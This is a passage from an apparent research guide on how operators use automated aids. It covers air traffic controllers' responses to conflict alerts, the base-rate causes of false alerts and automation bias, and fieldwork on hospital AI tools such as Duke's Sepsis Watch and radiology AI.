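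The controllers still work actively with the display. They move the cursor over lists of messages as part of a regular scan, confirm that automatic functions have finished, and clear alerts so that none is left unattended, a practice they call "display hygiene". Lamoureux and colleagues consider this physical activity critical to building a mental picture of the traffic. Mackay had made almost the same claim about handling paper. If both are right, controllers need to do something with each flight, and they can do it with a mouse. But neither study tested whether controllers remember less without the activity. The Canadian observers also work for the company that runs the system. They talked to eight controllers, chosen as opportunities arose, which is enough to show that these habits exist but not that they are typical. Satellite surveillance alone could explain much of the move away from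 strips.

### Repairs after automation in New England

Vaughan made her last visit to the four New England facilities in autumn 2017, 17 years after she began observing there. By then the system had new automation, and some of the controllers had moved into a new building that combined facilities. Her book, *Dead Reckoning* (2021), is named after the old navigators' method of deducing a ship's position when they could not observe it directly. Controllers do something similar when they predict where aircraft will be. Vaughan found that the automation and the new building interfered with these predictions.

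The controllers responded with what she calls repair. They were used to being given standard equipment and procedures for non-standard airspace and asking "How can we make this work here?" In 2017 they were also trying to correct inequalities in skill, competence and salary and restore what they had lost in the transition. Some of the damage was therefore to relations between people, which a usability test of the software wouldn't have detected. This damage presumably arose because the new building brought together groups that had previously worked apart.

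In ASA SKAT's *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning* (2022), Vaughan calls the book's analysis "far from a top down model". Politics, budgets and new technology change the organisation from outside, but controllers' repairs help determine the result. A review of the book, *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), explains that nearly all the changes she traced were patchwork, with people fitting new technology into existing arrangements bit by bit, and that the few attempts to redesign the whole system failed. This supports Mackay's preference for gradual change but doesn't show that gradual change is always better, because patchwork can also leave controllers using old equipment for decades. Vaughan describes how the ground system lagged behind the aircraft for lack of money.

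If controllers successfully compensate for a tool's faults, delays and errors may stay the same, and managers may wrongly conclude that the tool works well. The same tool could do badly in a centre whose controllers have less experience or less time. In 2017 the facilities were also short of staff, so fewer people were available to make these repairs when more were needed. Vaughan argues against cutting experienced controllers as waste, because having fewer of them would make a collision slightly more likely. Her fieldwork shows convincingly what those controllers do, but it can't measure that increase in risk. It also can't separate the effects of automation from those of the move and the staff shortage, because all three happened at about the same time.

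### Which warnings came true

The warning about displays that sort themselves has the best support. Controllers at Maastricht stopped using theirs, and American controllers with a different tool either lost track of flights or chose a sorting order with its own risks. The fieldworkers were also right that conflict tools would lack information in heavy traffic. Mackay's concern that new systems would reduce checks between colleagues has some support, since URET encouraged single-person staffing and let radar controllers make entries that their partners couldn't easily see.

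Contrary to expectation, digital recording seems to be no slower than paper, at least in the European systems that Huber and colleagues studied. The Atlanta controllers took longer to grant requests without paper strips, but they had no digital strips to use instead. Controllers' attachment to paper was also a poor guide to whether they could work without it. In 2008, Potthast was still asking why air traffic control relied on paper strips, but by 2020 much of Europe's lower airspace no longer used them.

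Mackay's most serious prediction was that radical changes to working practices would almost certainly overlook hidden safety factors and probably lead to "dangerous, perhaps fatal, situations". URET's designers did overlook some of these factors, but Corker and colleagues found no systematic increase in errors, and none of these studies traces an accident to the loss of paper. However, yearly errors at Memphis varied so much (18, 31, 42 and 22 from 1999 to 2002) that nobody would notice a few more caused by a new tool. Mackay probably overstated the danger, though the available figures don't rule out a modest one.

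Researchers have not settled whether writing and handling strips improves memory. The 1993 experiment is evidence against a benefit from writing, and the Canadian account suggests that other kinds of handling can take its place. To test the idea properly, experimenters could have controllers work for periods with paper strips, digital strips they place themselves, and an automatically sorted list, then interrupt them without warning after each period and ask where their aircraft are.

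### Did fieldwork shape the tools that worked?

Controllers influenced URET. MITRE reports that it made several major upgrades after field trials began in 1996, partly in response to controllers' comments. Corker and colleagues' interviews indicate that controllers' reactions led the designers to bring back automatic conflict detection and electronic strips. But Corker and colleagues also concluded from the interviews that the developers had concentrated on how to build the system and given little attention to what system to build. The tests mostly checked whether the software was robust and met its specification. Training covered how to operate it but not how to fit it into the job. The controllers had negotiated an agreement that postponed judging URET's usefulness until it was fully in service.

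There is much less evidence that ethnographers influenced these tools. At the French research centre, Mackay saw no sign that engineers had taken account of the sociologists' work when designing new systems. NATS's concerns about coordination resemble the Lancaster findings, but its account doesn't mention ethnography, and it could have learned the same things from its own controllers and human factors specialists. The traffic managers' scheduling tool in Denver is still a better example of observation changing software that people then used. The ethnographers were right about several of the problems, but designers seem to have rediscovered most of them, often after installation.

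### Planning a return visit

A return visit needs some preparation before the tool arrives. The steps below are for a control room but would suit a hospital ward with few changes.

1. Write down what the designers expect and what the fieldworkers predict, and date both. Make each prediction specific enough to be wrong. "Controllers will take longer to find a flight when the list reorders itself" is testable, while "the tool will disrupt teamwork" is too vague.
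2. Record the old way of working at a few positions in light and heavy traffic. Include the number of staff, the phone calls, the handwritten notes and the time it takes to answer a request.
3. Go back a few weeks after installation to see how people learn the tool, and again after about a year, when any extra staff or special immunity from blame has probably ended.
4. Watch before asking. Count how often operators use each function without prompting, and look for pads, sticky notes and other substitutes that they have made for themselves. Compare the results with the log.
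5. Attend the situations that the trials left out, such as a change of controller in heavy traffic or work during an equipment failure.
6. List everything else that has changed since the first visit, including staffing, training, traffic and the building. If possible, visit a similar unit that doesn't have the tool yet.
7. For each function that people don't use, find out whether it works badly, whether they don't need it, or whether the person who was supposed to use it is no longer there.
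8. Ask operators what they have had to fix, and whether anyone outside the room knows about it.

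## Finding out when operators believe an aid and when they check it

American controllers opened at most about 2% of the conflict alerts that URET produced, but that count doesn't show whether they were right to leave the rest alone. They may have judged an alert false, already dealt with the problem, or failed to notice the alert. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to follow individual alerts from before they appear until the aircraft are safely past each other.

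### Following single alerts

The FAA studied controllers' responses to safety alerts on a large scale after two events in early 2006, a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, in which controllers seemed not to have noticed an alert or not to have responded properly. For *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) collected alert data from 22 facilities and mainly selected the sectors and hours with the most alerts. Analysts then listened to radio and telephone recordings from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it, and summarised what controllers and pilots said about the aircraft involved, so they could compare the time of each response with the time of the alert. Clock errors could distort this comparison. One recording from Minneapolis gained about ten seconds in an hour, which is enough to reverse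 the apparent order of an instruction and an alert.

A response could be an instruction to turn or climb, a warning to the pilot about nearby traffic, or a call to another controller. A routine descent may happen to end a conflict, so the analysts separately marked instructions that clearly dealt with the conflict, such as a turn that the controller told the pilot was for traffic. They left out aircraft that were probably talking to a sector whose tape they didn't have, because a missing recording would have looked like an ignored alert.

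Recordings don't show where a controller was looking, and they can miss how two controllers sitting side by side settled a problem without using the phone. An ethnographer in the room can fill some of these gaps by noting what the controller was doing when the alert appeared, which other displays they looked at, and who else got involved. Playing the recording back to the controller soon afterwards can help fill the remaining gaps.

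| What the record shows | What may have happened | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The controller acts before the alert | The controller had already seen the problem | Earlier instructions, or a remark to a colleague |
| The controller acts soon after the alert | The alert prompted the action, or the controller was about to act anyway | Video of where the controller was looking, then a playback |
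| Nobody acts and the aircraft stay apart | The controller judged the alert false, had an arrangement with the pilot, or missed it | What the controller checked and can say about the two aircraft |
| Nobody acts and the aircraft come too close | The controller missed the alert, disbelieved it, or had too little time | The incident report and the timing of the alert |
| No alert appears and the aircraft come too close | The controller relied on the tool's silence, or would have missed the conflict anyway | Incident reports and radar recordings |

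Automation bias is the tendency to trust an aid's output, or to take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, when other evidence shows otherwise. A log of alerts can help researchers find controllers who followed a bad alert, but not those who relied on the absence of one, because the log has no entry for those cases. Researchers have to look for them in incident reports or stage them in a simulator.

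### How often controllers had already acted

The FAA team's final sample included 607 conflict alerts. Controllers made no recorded response to 62% of the alerts in en-route centres and 44% at facilities that handle traffic near airports. When they did respond, 67% of the aircraft got the response before the alert appeared. When a controller warned a pilot about other traffic before an alert, the warning typically came about a minute and a half ahead of it. Controllers evidently found most of these conflicts themselves.

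Even when controllers responded after the alert, their response often had little visible connection with it. In 23 cases, the controller's first response was a control instruction given after the alert, with a median delay of 88 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues think the controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, though some of these may have been routine instructions that the pilot would have received anyway. Only three first responses after the alert were instructions that clearly dealt with the conflict. Their median delay was about four seconds, as one would expect if the controller had learned something new and urgent from the alert.

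Many alerts concerned situations that the software couldn't recognise as harmless. About half of the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts were on military, training or other special flights, whose movements controllers had often arranged beforehand. Almost a third of the en-route alerts lasted a single radar update, 12 seconds or less, so they ended before a reaction could have made any difference. A pilot may also have agreed to keep clear of another aircraft by sight, which lets the two safely fly closer than the radar rules allow, but the software has no record of the agreement.

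Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. They seem to have reached the higher figure by adding the 62% of en-route alerts that got no response to two-thirds of the other 38%, where the controller had acted before the alert. This probably counts too many alerts as useless. An alert can remind a controller that a pilot hasn't yet made the turn, and a controller who is silent on the tape may have spoken to someone across the desk. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) uses the lower figures of 62 and 44% as its estimate. Both estimates come mostly from the hours with the most alerts, so they may not apply to an ordinary shift.

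None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to a recorded operational error, but this does not rule out a low error rate. For a random sample with no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of cases, which here is about one error in 500 alerts. At that rate, the 36,705 conflict alerts that the facilities produced in the periods for which they supplied data would have led to about 70 errors. The study shows that leaving an alert alone was usually harmless, but the accidents that prompted the study were much too rare for a sample of this size to include one.

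### Why a good detector gives so many false alerts

Part of the explanation is that even an accurate tool can give many false alerts when real conflicts are rare. Suppose a hypothetical tool examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 will lose separation if nobody acts. It catches 99% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 1% of the other pairs. On average, it flags 9.9 of the 10 real conflicts and 9.9 of the 990 harmless pairs, so about half of its alerts are false, although it is right about 99% of pairs.

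In general, if *p* is the proportion of pairs that are real conflicts, *s* the proportion of real conflicts that the tool catches, and *f* the proportion of harmless pairs that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are true = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

When real conflicts are rare, the share of alerts that are true depends far more on *f* than on *s*. In the example, catching every conflict instead of 99% would hardly change that share, while cutting the false flags from 1% of harmless pairs to 0.1% would raise it from 50% to 91%.

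*p* depends partly on the operators. If controllers solve nine of the ten conflicts before the tool examines them, only one real conflict is left among the 1,000 pairs. The tool then produces about one true alert and ten false ones, so the share of true alerts falls from 50% to 9% even though the software hasn't changed. Controllers' interventions also make false alerts hard to count in the field, because once a controller has turned an aircraft, nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise.

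In the original example, the tool gives no alert for 980 pairs and misses an average of 0.1 real conflicts among them, or about one in every 9,800 such pairs. An operator would have to use the tool for a long time to learn from experience that it can miss a conflict. People who are properly sceptical of such a tool's alerts may still rely too heavily on the absence of one.

Designers can reduce false alerts by having the tool look less far ahead, but the remaining alerts give less warning. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions, one of which is due to turn in 12 seconds. A tool that doesn't know about the turn issues an alert, and the problem disappears when the aircraft turns. Waiting longer would have avoided the false alert, but if the pilot had forgotten to turn, the controller would have had less time to respond.

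A single reliability figure can therefore be misleading. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do better with no automation than with automation that is less than 70% reliable. The tool in the example is 99% reliable counting every pair and 50% reliable counting only alerts, so anyone applying that threshold has to say which measure of reliability they are using.

### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones

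People may stop responding to an alarm that is usually wrong, which researchers call the "cry-wolf" effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues thought this might have contributed to the accidents. They had some reason to worry, since accident investigators once found that someone at an American facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude alerts with paper and masking tape. They also cited a study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. But their evidence that false alerts lead professionals to miss real ones came from other kinds of work, and they couldn't test the effect with their own recordings.

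Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether false alerts produced a cry-wolf effect. They used radar tracks from five facilities to examine 497 conflict alerts. For each one, they determined whether a loss of separation had really been approaching, whether an aircraft changed course, and how long the change took. They classified 47% of the alerts as false, but found no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts did not respond to true ones less often or more slowly, and those facilities did not have more losses of separation.

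This study is better evidence about controllers than an analogy with anaesthetists. The likely explanation is that controllers often acted before the alert, as they had in the FAA recordings. Someone who is already looking for conflicts loses little by distrusting the alarm. But the study had only about 260 true alerts across five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. The facilities presumably differed in other ways too, and radar tracks don't show why an aircraft turned.

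The result may not apply where nearly every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examines a system for upper airspace in West Africa that produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts who reviewed the alerts for the study judged 313 to be false. The controllers also had accurate tools, including one that compared flight plans for conflicts and others that checked whether aircraft were keeping to their routes and heights. The paper warns that if a frequently false alarm sounds the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard all of them. A researcher in such a control room should find out whether controllers distrust only the one alert or every alarm with the same sound.

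### Where UK controllers trust their tools

The controllers who spoke to Procter and Rouncefield trusted some tools more than others, and their trust in a tool also varied with the situation. One said a tool could overload its user by showing many potential conflicts for an aircraft the controller wanted to move to a higher altitude. "At least half" of these were never conflicts, the controller said, and users had to "get good at weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". In the same paper, *Trustworthy AI*, the controller who called 90% of a tool's work "spot on" also advised caution in the occasional places where he or she had "been caught out" before.

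These two remarks could both be true of the same tool, though they sound contradictory. A tool that is right about the great majority of aircraft can still be wrong in half of its alerts. The paper doesn't name the tools, so the controllers may have been describing different ones. Either way, both describe relying on a tool in some circumstances and doubting it in others.

Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for this knowledge of where a tool is and isn't reliable. Controllers keep adjusting this knowledge as they work. The first controller's trust seems to have been low for aircraft about to climb, which makes sense because aircraft climb at different rates, and a small error in the predicted rate can mean that an aircraft is at a different height than expected when another crosses its path.

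One exchange in the FAA recordings is an unusually clear example of an operator knowing when not to believe an aid. A pilot asked why flying an approach exactly as published set off low-altitude alerts. The controller replied that someone had entered the wrong safe heights for the area into the system, and that a normal descent after a certain point made it start "going bananas". The controller knew where the false alerts occurred and what caused them, but still passed them on to pilots because the rules required it. A researcher who saw only a log of the controller responding to each alert might have concluded that the controller believed them.

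Procter and Rouncefield list four resources that controllers use to decide how far to believe a tool. They draw on their own and their colleagues' experience to recognise unusual cases in which they should check it. They know something about how it works, for example that it depends on the instructions controllers have issued. When in doubt, they query the tool and compare it with the others available. They are also trained never to base a decision on tools alone.

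Observers can look for each of these, but some are easier to find than others. A query leaves a record in the log, and a glance at another display may be visible on video. A controller who remembers being caught out may only pause, and the researcher will need to ask why. The training rule is work as imagined, or what instructors want controllers to do. Researchers still have to find out whether controllers check a tool when they are busy and it has been right all morning.

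Controllers also pass on what they know. One told Procter and Rouncefield that controllers watch which heights and shortcuts their colleagues use, and talk about why. This presumably saves newcomers from discovering every fault themselves, but mistaken beliefs can spread the same way. Vaughan found that different watches of American controllers use their tools differently, and the UK controllers say the same of their own watches.

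Researchers can compare two watches that use the same tool in the same sectors. For one kind of alert, such as a predicted conflict with a climbing aircraft, they can record how often each watch checks it, what it uses to check, and what happens next. They should choose periods with similar traffic, because a quieter watch has more time to check. If one watch dismisses alerts that the other investigates, these records may show which watch better understands the tool's faults. The UK study doesn't report such a comparison, so the evidence for a difference between watches is so far controllers' own accounts.

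The researchers should also record who was working with whom. Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers used more shortcuts and unspoken agreements with experienced colleagues they knew well, and made their intentions more explicit with newcomers. With colleagues they didn't know, they could at least rely on the training and tests that had qualified them. So a controller who checks an alert more carefully than usual may be doing so because they doubt the colleague about to receive the aircraft rather than the tool.

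### Acting without settling the doubt

*Uncertainty management in enroute air traffic control* (Corver and Grote, 2016) describes controllers who neither believed a prediction nor checked it. Corver, who worked for the Swiss air navigation company, watched more than 86 controllers, for 80 hours in Zurich and 50 hours in Geneva. She looked over their shoulders and took notes, sketched traffic situations, and talked with them during breaks and after shifts.

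Controllers often tried to reduce their uncertainty. When two systems disagreed about whether military airspace was available, they phoned the military or a neighbouring sector. In thunderstorms, they combined information from the weather display, the radar, pilots' requests and other aircraft's detours. They often worked on a solution at the same time, such as a route that avoided the military airspace in case it turned out to be closed.

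At other times, they accepted the uncertainty and made sure it didn't matter. If they couldn't predict what a light aircraft outside their control would do, and contacting it would take too long, they kept other traffic further away than the rules required. In one case, a neighbouring centre had agreed to a solution for two aircraft but hadn't carried it out, so the Swiss controllers kept their own aircraft on their radio frequency past the usual handover point until they were sure it was safe. Several told Corver that there is always a backup plan, even when nobody mentions it.

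Controllers sometimes even made their own picture of the traffic less certain to help others. They let a pilot decide when to begin a descent, allowed an aircraft to steer around a storm without fixing where it would rejoin its route, or released an aircraft early to the next sector so it could start turning. They set limits when they did this and could usually take back control.

Operators can believe an aid without being willing to depend on it, which complicates any measure of reliance. Suppose a tool predicts that two aircraft will pass six miles apart, when the minimum is five, and the controller turns one of them anyway. Someone reading the log might conclude that the controller didn't believe the tool or didn't understand it. But the controller may think the prediction is probably right and still not want to depend on it in a strong wind. To find out, the researcher has to ask what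 the controller expected to happen without the turn.

Time pressure also affects whether operators check an aid. When rushed, controllers preferred quick, safe options over looking for more information. An operator who checks an aid carefully in a quiet hour may therefore not check it in a busy one.

The Geneva centre had conflict detection tools, while Zurich had only tools for planning and measuring. The Geneva tools deliberately left out wind and other sources of variation, and used prediction methods similar to the controllers' own. Controllers could therefore follow how a prediction was made and allow for the wind themselves. They could also ask for an analysis of two aircraft crossing at the same height. Corver and Grote argue that a simple method that controllers understand may be better than a sophisticated one that still isn't reliable, because controllers who use the simple one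 keep practising their own predictions. The argument is plausible, but they didn't compare errors with the two kinds of tool. Corver also saw no emergencies, when controllers would have the least time to correct a prediction mentally.

### When people followed wrong predictions

The UK controllers believed that experience had taught them where their tools fail. An experiment at Ohio State University gives a reason to be careful about such beliefs. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive care cases, rating their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

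All participants saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The researchers gave them either no help from an AI system, a percentage predicting the need for emergency care, notes marking relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. The algorithm was right in some cases, mediocre in some and badly wrong in others.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that participants had become more concerned about the stable patients than about those in danger. They also showed clear automation bias. When they saw the algorithm's wrong predictions, they got some cases wrong that they found easy by themselves,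 even though the evidence against the predictions was on the same screen.

The notes didn't help much. Alone, they had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says overwhelmed everything else. Further analysis suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey and colleagues argue that the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, and don't think they were being lazy or had consciously left the decision to the computer.

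The experiment had enough participants to make its main result convincing for people like them, but it is much weaker evidence about experienced nurses, since only 12 were licensed. Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but this experiment alone couldn't establish that for experts. The percentages also don't show whether such a tool would help or harm patients overall, because that depends on how often it is badly wrong. A tool could improve average performance and still cause serious errors in a few cases, so Morey and colleagues want evaluators to report its good, mediocre and poor predictions separately.

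### Why controllers might do better, or only think they do

Ten cases are hardly enough to learn how an algorithm tends to behave, and controllers have had much more time. A UK controller must work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, and may handle hundreds of aircraft with the same tool in that time. But people can use a tool for years without finding out which of its outputs were wrong.

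Operators need feedback to learn when to trust an aid, and controllers often get it within minutes. If a controller leaves two aircraft alone despite an alert, the radar soon shows how close they came. But if the controller turns one of them, no one sees how close they would have come otherwise. Controllers therefore learn much more about the alerts they ignore than about the ones they obey. A nurse who calls for help early also can't see what would have happened without the call, and a radiologist who questions an AI result may wait weeks to learn who was right.

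Experience is also more useful when a tool's errors recur in the same situations. The controller who had been "caught out here before" could expect the same problem there again, and the faulty safe heights in the American system produced the same false alert on the same approach. Misleading predictions about patients may be harder to recognise if they depend on combinations of symptoms that seldom recur. A software update can change when errors occur. Controllers who have learned to disregard alerts about climbing aircraft might keep doing so after engineers have fixed the problem, so researchers should note the software version and return after a major change.

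Controllers can compare a prediction with the radar, other tools, colleagues and the pilot, and a nurse on a ward can go and look at the patient. Participants in the experiment couldn't look at the patient, but they did have the vital signs, so a second source isn't enough by itself. It may matter more that controllers often form a view of the traffic before the alert appears, while the participants saw the prediction together with the evidence. Researchers could test this by having some nurses record their concern before they see the prediction and others only afterwards. If early judgement protects people, the nurses who record their concern first should change their ratings less when the prediction is wrong, but still change them when it is right. If they resist changing them in both cases, recording first has only made them less willing to change their ratings.

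The simplest explanation is that the two studies measured different things. The experiment measured what people did with wrong predictions, whereas the UK controllers described the errors they knew about, which leaves out any they never noticed. Morey and colleagues mention a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Controllers get better feedback than those developers did, but their confidence still doesn't show how many errors they miss. The two findings are compatible, since controllers could be very good at spotting familiar false alerts and as vulnerable as the nursing students to a new kind of error.

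A field study followed by a simulator experiment could test whether experienced controllers know when a tool is unreliable. Researchers would first ask each controller to list the situations in which they distrust the tool, then compare the lists with several months of recorded traffic. The same controllers would then use a simulator in which the tool makes errors both in those situations and in others that nobody listed. The errors would include real conflicts for which no alert appears. Controllers who know when the tool is unreliable should catch more of the listed errors than controllers new to the tool, without rejecting more of its correct predictions. Their results on the unlisted errors would show how far that skill extends beyond the situations they listed.

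## Finding the extra work that keeps a hospital AI tool in use

An air traffic controller who doubts an alert can check the radar and speak to the pilot within seconds, but in a hospital the person who sees a prediction often can't act on it alone. A nurse may see a patient's risk score but need a doctor to order the treatment and another nurse to give it. Somebody has to pass the information along, and the plan for the tool may not include this step. Researchers can find this work by writing down the planned steps from prediction to treatment and comparing them with what people do.

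The tools in this section use machine learning, in which software finds the combinations of data that predicted an outcome in past cases and uses them to predict new ones. The three main studies followed tools that clinicians used between about 2018 and 2020. The tools' accuracy figures are now out of date, but the studies are still good examples of how to find the extra work that keeps a tool in use.

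### Getting a sepsis score to a doctor

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and it is the leading cause of death among patients in American hospitals. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built to detect sepsis early and make sure that patients were treated. An earlier system had shown pop-up warnings in the electronic patient record, more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. Doctors also told the developers that most failures came after detection, when staff didn't finish the dozens of treatment steps required within six hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports that only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department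 in mid-2018 received antibiotics and two essential tests within three hours.

Every hour, the new model estimated the chance that each adult in the department would develop sepsis within the next four hours. Patients whose chance was above 60% got a red card. Every five minutes, a separate program checked for patients who already met the hospital's criteria for sepsis and gave them a black card. The cards appeared on a tablet carried by a rapid response nurse, whose job is to go to patients anywhere in the hospital who are getting worse. The nurse was supposed to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about every card. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse would track the treatment on the tablet until it was complete. The nurse could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment.

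On an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and another 7 were at high risk, so under the plan nurses would discuss about 21 patients a day by phone. At the threshold for a red card, only 20% of the model's warnings were correct. If that held in daily use, one or two of the seven red cards would be right, and part of the nurses' new job would be interrupting senior doctors about patients who mostly weren't going to develop sepsis.

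Sepsis Watch went into use in November 2018. An anthropologist with independent funding conducted 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation during the project. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) draws on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. Both studies found that the nurses did a good deal of work that wasn't in the plan.

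Before phoning a doctor, a nurse would leave the app and read the patient's full record. The design team hadn't asked for this. One person described it as "due diligence", because the doctor was likely to ask questions that the card couldn't answer. Nurses mentioned a detail from the record early in the call to show they had looked into the case. They asked whether it was a good time to talk, avoided calling just before a change of shift, and waited until they could discuss several patients from the same part of the department in one call. They were also asked why the model had given a patient a high score, which no one could answer because the scores came with no explanation.

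Some of this tact caused delays. Nurses who felt unsure about a red card often waited for more test results before calling the doctor, although the model was meant to give an early warning. If the doctor was resuscitating someone, it could take an hour or two to get through.

The doctors had extra work too. At first the nurses phoned only them about a diagnosis, so they had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse and pass the message on. One doctor described every phone call as "completely disruptive to workflow", and said it was worse when the call contained nothing new. Such calls happened partly because the model's developers had included clinicians' own actions, such as giving antibiotics, in the data to improve the predictions. A doctor told Sandhu that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. If the order did prompt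 the call, the doctor's own suspicion had raised the score, and the nurse was phoning to report that suspicion back. Air traffic controllers similarly got conflict alerts for problems they were already solving.

### Who got credit for the work

Elish and Watkins argue in *Repairing Innovation* that introducing Sepsis Watch to the hospital broke existing social arrangements, and that the rapid response nurses did most of the repairs. Before the project these nurses had little to do with emergency doctors. Now they were phoning doctors who outranked them, and whom they often didn't know, to suggest that a patient might need treatment. Elish and Watkins call the effort of doing this without giving offence emotional labour, and say that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue it. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk with a Duke nurse practitioner and a manager of the project, includes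 the nurses' knowledge of the team's schedules in the same work. Vaughan used "repair" in much the same way to describe what controllers in New England did after automation.

The argument is convincing about the reading, timing and tact, but the developers had planned the phone call from the start. They chose a nurse as go-between because staff had ignored the pop-ups, and doctors confirmed that a phone call got their attention when a pop-up didn't. Some nurses also didn't find the job a burden. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the ward, and several were proud of it. A researcher looking for exploited workers could easily leave out these views.

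The hospital did count some of the labour. Sendak's report puts the staff time for putting the tool into use at about 8,000 hours, roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting the students and trainees who helped. The hospital created a full-time post to work with the clinicians. In the four weeks before the launch, staff spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between nurses, doctors and other groups. The nurses, however, used the tablet alongside their other duties around the hospital and handed it over at the end of each 12-hour shift.

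Nurses also began using a standard paper template alongside the tablet app, as controllers at Maastricht had kept notepads beside their electronic strips. The developers treated this as information about what the app was missing, and didn't try to abolish the paper. In January 2019 they raised the limit on comments from 80 characters to 200 and added a mark for treatments that a doctor had ordered but nobody had yet given.

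These accounts are good evidence of what the nurses did but weaker evidence of how much it helped, because none reports whether more patients survived. Several authors had built the tool, and 4 of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped to develop it. That would tend to make the reports more favourable, so the doctors' complaints in them are more believable.

### Three radiology departments with different habits

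In the Duke project the extra work passed between people, whereas Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied work that a single doctor does alone at a screen. They spent ten months in 2019 with 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. They observed for over 500 hours, documented more than 1,000 cases and carried out 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud because they were teaching students, so the researchers could record judgments that would otherwise have gone unspoken.

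Three departments each had a tool that used neural networks, a form of machine learning, and displayed no reasons for its results. In all three, the plan was for the radiologist to form an opinion first, then look at the AI result, then decide. In most of the cases the researchers observed, the radiologist's first opinion differed from the AI result.

Chest radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths in the lung that may be cancer. They used CT scans, which show the body in hundreds of thin slices, and an AI tool that circled suspected nodules. When the tool circled something unexpected, the radiologist zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One doctor examined three circles in places he hadn't flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Radiologists in this department regularly changed their minds after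 such checks, and even when they overruled the tool they felt surer of their diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices", meaning whatever experts do to relate the tool's answer to their own.

The breast radiologists each assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a typical case. Their tool marked suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), but it also marked old scars and harmless calcium deposits that the radiologist had already considered. The radiologists glanced at the marks and usually dismissed them. One said that the tool "isn't helping anybody" and was just another step. If checking the marks took only ten seconds a patient, a radiologist reading 100 mammograms a day would spend about 17 minutes on it.

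In the children's department, radiologists estimated the age of a child's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a textbook. They did seven or eight of these a day and found them fairly easy. The tool put its estimate straight into the draft report. The radiologists worked in whole years, so an answer such as "11 years 8 months" puzzled them. In about two-thirds of cases, the tool's estimate differed from theirs. They looked again at the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new, and rarely changed their opinion. Showing which parts of the hand had most influenced the result was technically possible, but Urbanside hadn't installed that function.

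To see how radiologists used the tool, an observer had to watch what they did in the half-minute after opening its results. Nearly everyone in all three departments opened the results, so a log of mouse clicks would have made it look as if all three used their tools as planned.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the chest radiologists made the effort because the tool reduced their uncertainty, they had somewhat more time, and a CT scan gave them plenty to check. This is reasonable, but three departments are too few to tell which of these reasons mattered most. The study also doesn't show that the chest department made better diagnoses. The breast radiologists may often have been right to ignore a mark, and nobody followed the patients long enough to find out. Lebovitz and colleagues write that the other two departments mostly accepted or ignored results without much thought, though nearly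 all the cases they describe are of doctors ignoring them.

The study does establish that the tools took extra time in all three departments, even on simple cases. The tool gave a second opinion on every patient, whereas radiologists ask a colleague for one only when they are in serious doubt. Vendors tend to sell such tools as a way to improve efficiency. If a manager believes them and cuts the time allowed for each scan, radiologists will probably first cut back on the checking that made the chest tool useful.

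### Photographs that the software refused

Some of the extra work comes before the tool produces any output. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were screening people with diabetes for retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. The fieldwork ran alongside a study of the software's accuracy.

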